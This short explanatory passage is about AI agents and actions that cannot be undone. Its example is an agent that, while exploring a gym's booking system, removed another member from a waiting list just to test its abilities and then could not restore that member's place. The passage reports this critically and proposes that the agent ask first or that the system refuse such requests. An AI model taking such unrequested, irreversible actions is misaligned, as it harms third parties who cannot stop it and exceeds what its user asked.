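Some actions can't be undone because they affect other people. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. When its user asked it to reverse this, it couldn't put the member back in the same place. That member had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. Before actions like this, the agent has to ask, or the booking system has to refuse requests that affect somebody else's place.
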